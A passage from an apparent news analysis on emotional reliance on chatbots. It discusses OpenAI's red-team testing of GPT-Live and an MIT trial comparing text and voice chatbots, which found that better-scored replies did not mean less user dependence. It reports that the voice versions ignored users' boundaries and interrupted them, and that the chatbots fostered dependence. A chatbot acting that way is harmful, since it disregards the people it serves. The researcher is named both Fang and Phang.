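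Red teamers also encountered the problem in early tests of GPT-Live. OpenAI says emotional reliance was among the risks it prioritized afterward, and that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust. It doesn't publish the red teamers' results, so it's unclear how this fits with the score of 0.82. The problem may also matter more now, because OpenAI designed GPT-Live to make conversation feel more natural, and its 2024 account of emotional reliance began with that quality.

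Better scores wouldn't prove that users were better off, because OpenAI scored the model's replies and didn't examine what happened to users. The MIT trial shows how widely reply scores and user outcomes can differ. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbot's messages. It labeled 47% of the text version's messages as empathetic, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text version also reminded users of the value of human connections more often, in 23% of messages against 15% and 12%. It ignored users' boundaries far less often, in 3% of messages against 14% and 12%, perhaps because the voice versions sometimes interrupted users mid-thought.

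After four weeks, the people who used text were no less dependent than those who used either voice, and possibly slightly more so, even though anyone scoring those replies would have ranked text first. The empathy in the text replies may have contributed, since people find it easy to return to a considerate companion.

Phang and colleagues warn that harm from repeated use may not show up in any single conversation, or even in a user's conversations taken together. To detect it, a company would have to ask users about their sleep, friends and attempts to use the chatbot less, and keep asking for longer than four weeks. It would also need a comparison group of people who don't use a chatbot, which is harder to arrange now that so many people do.
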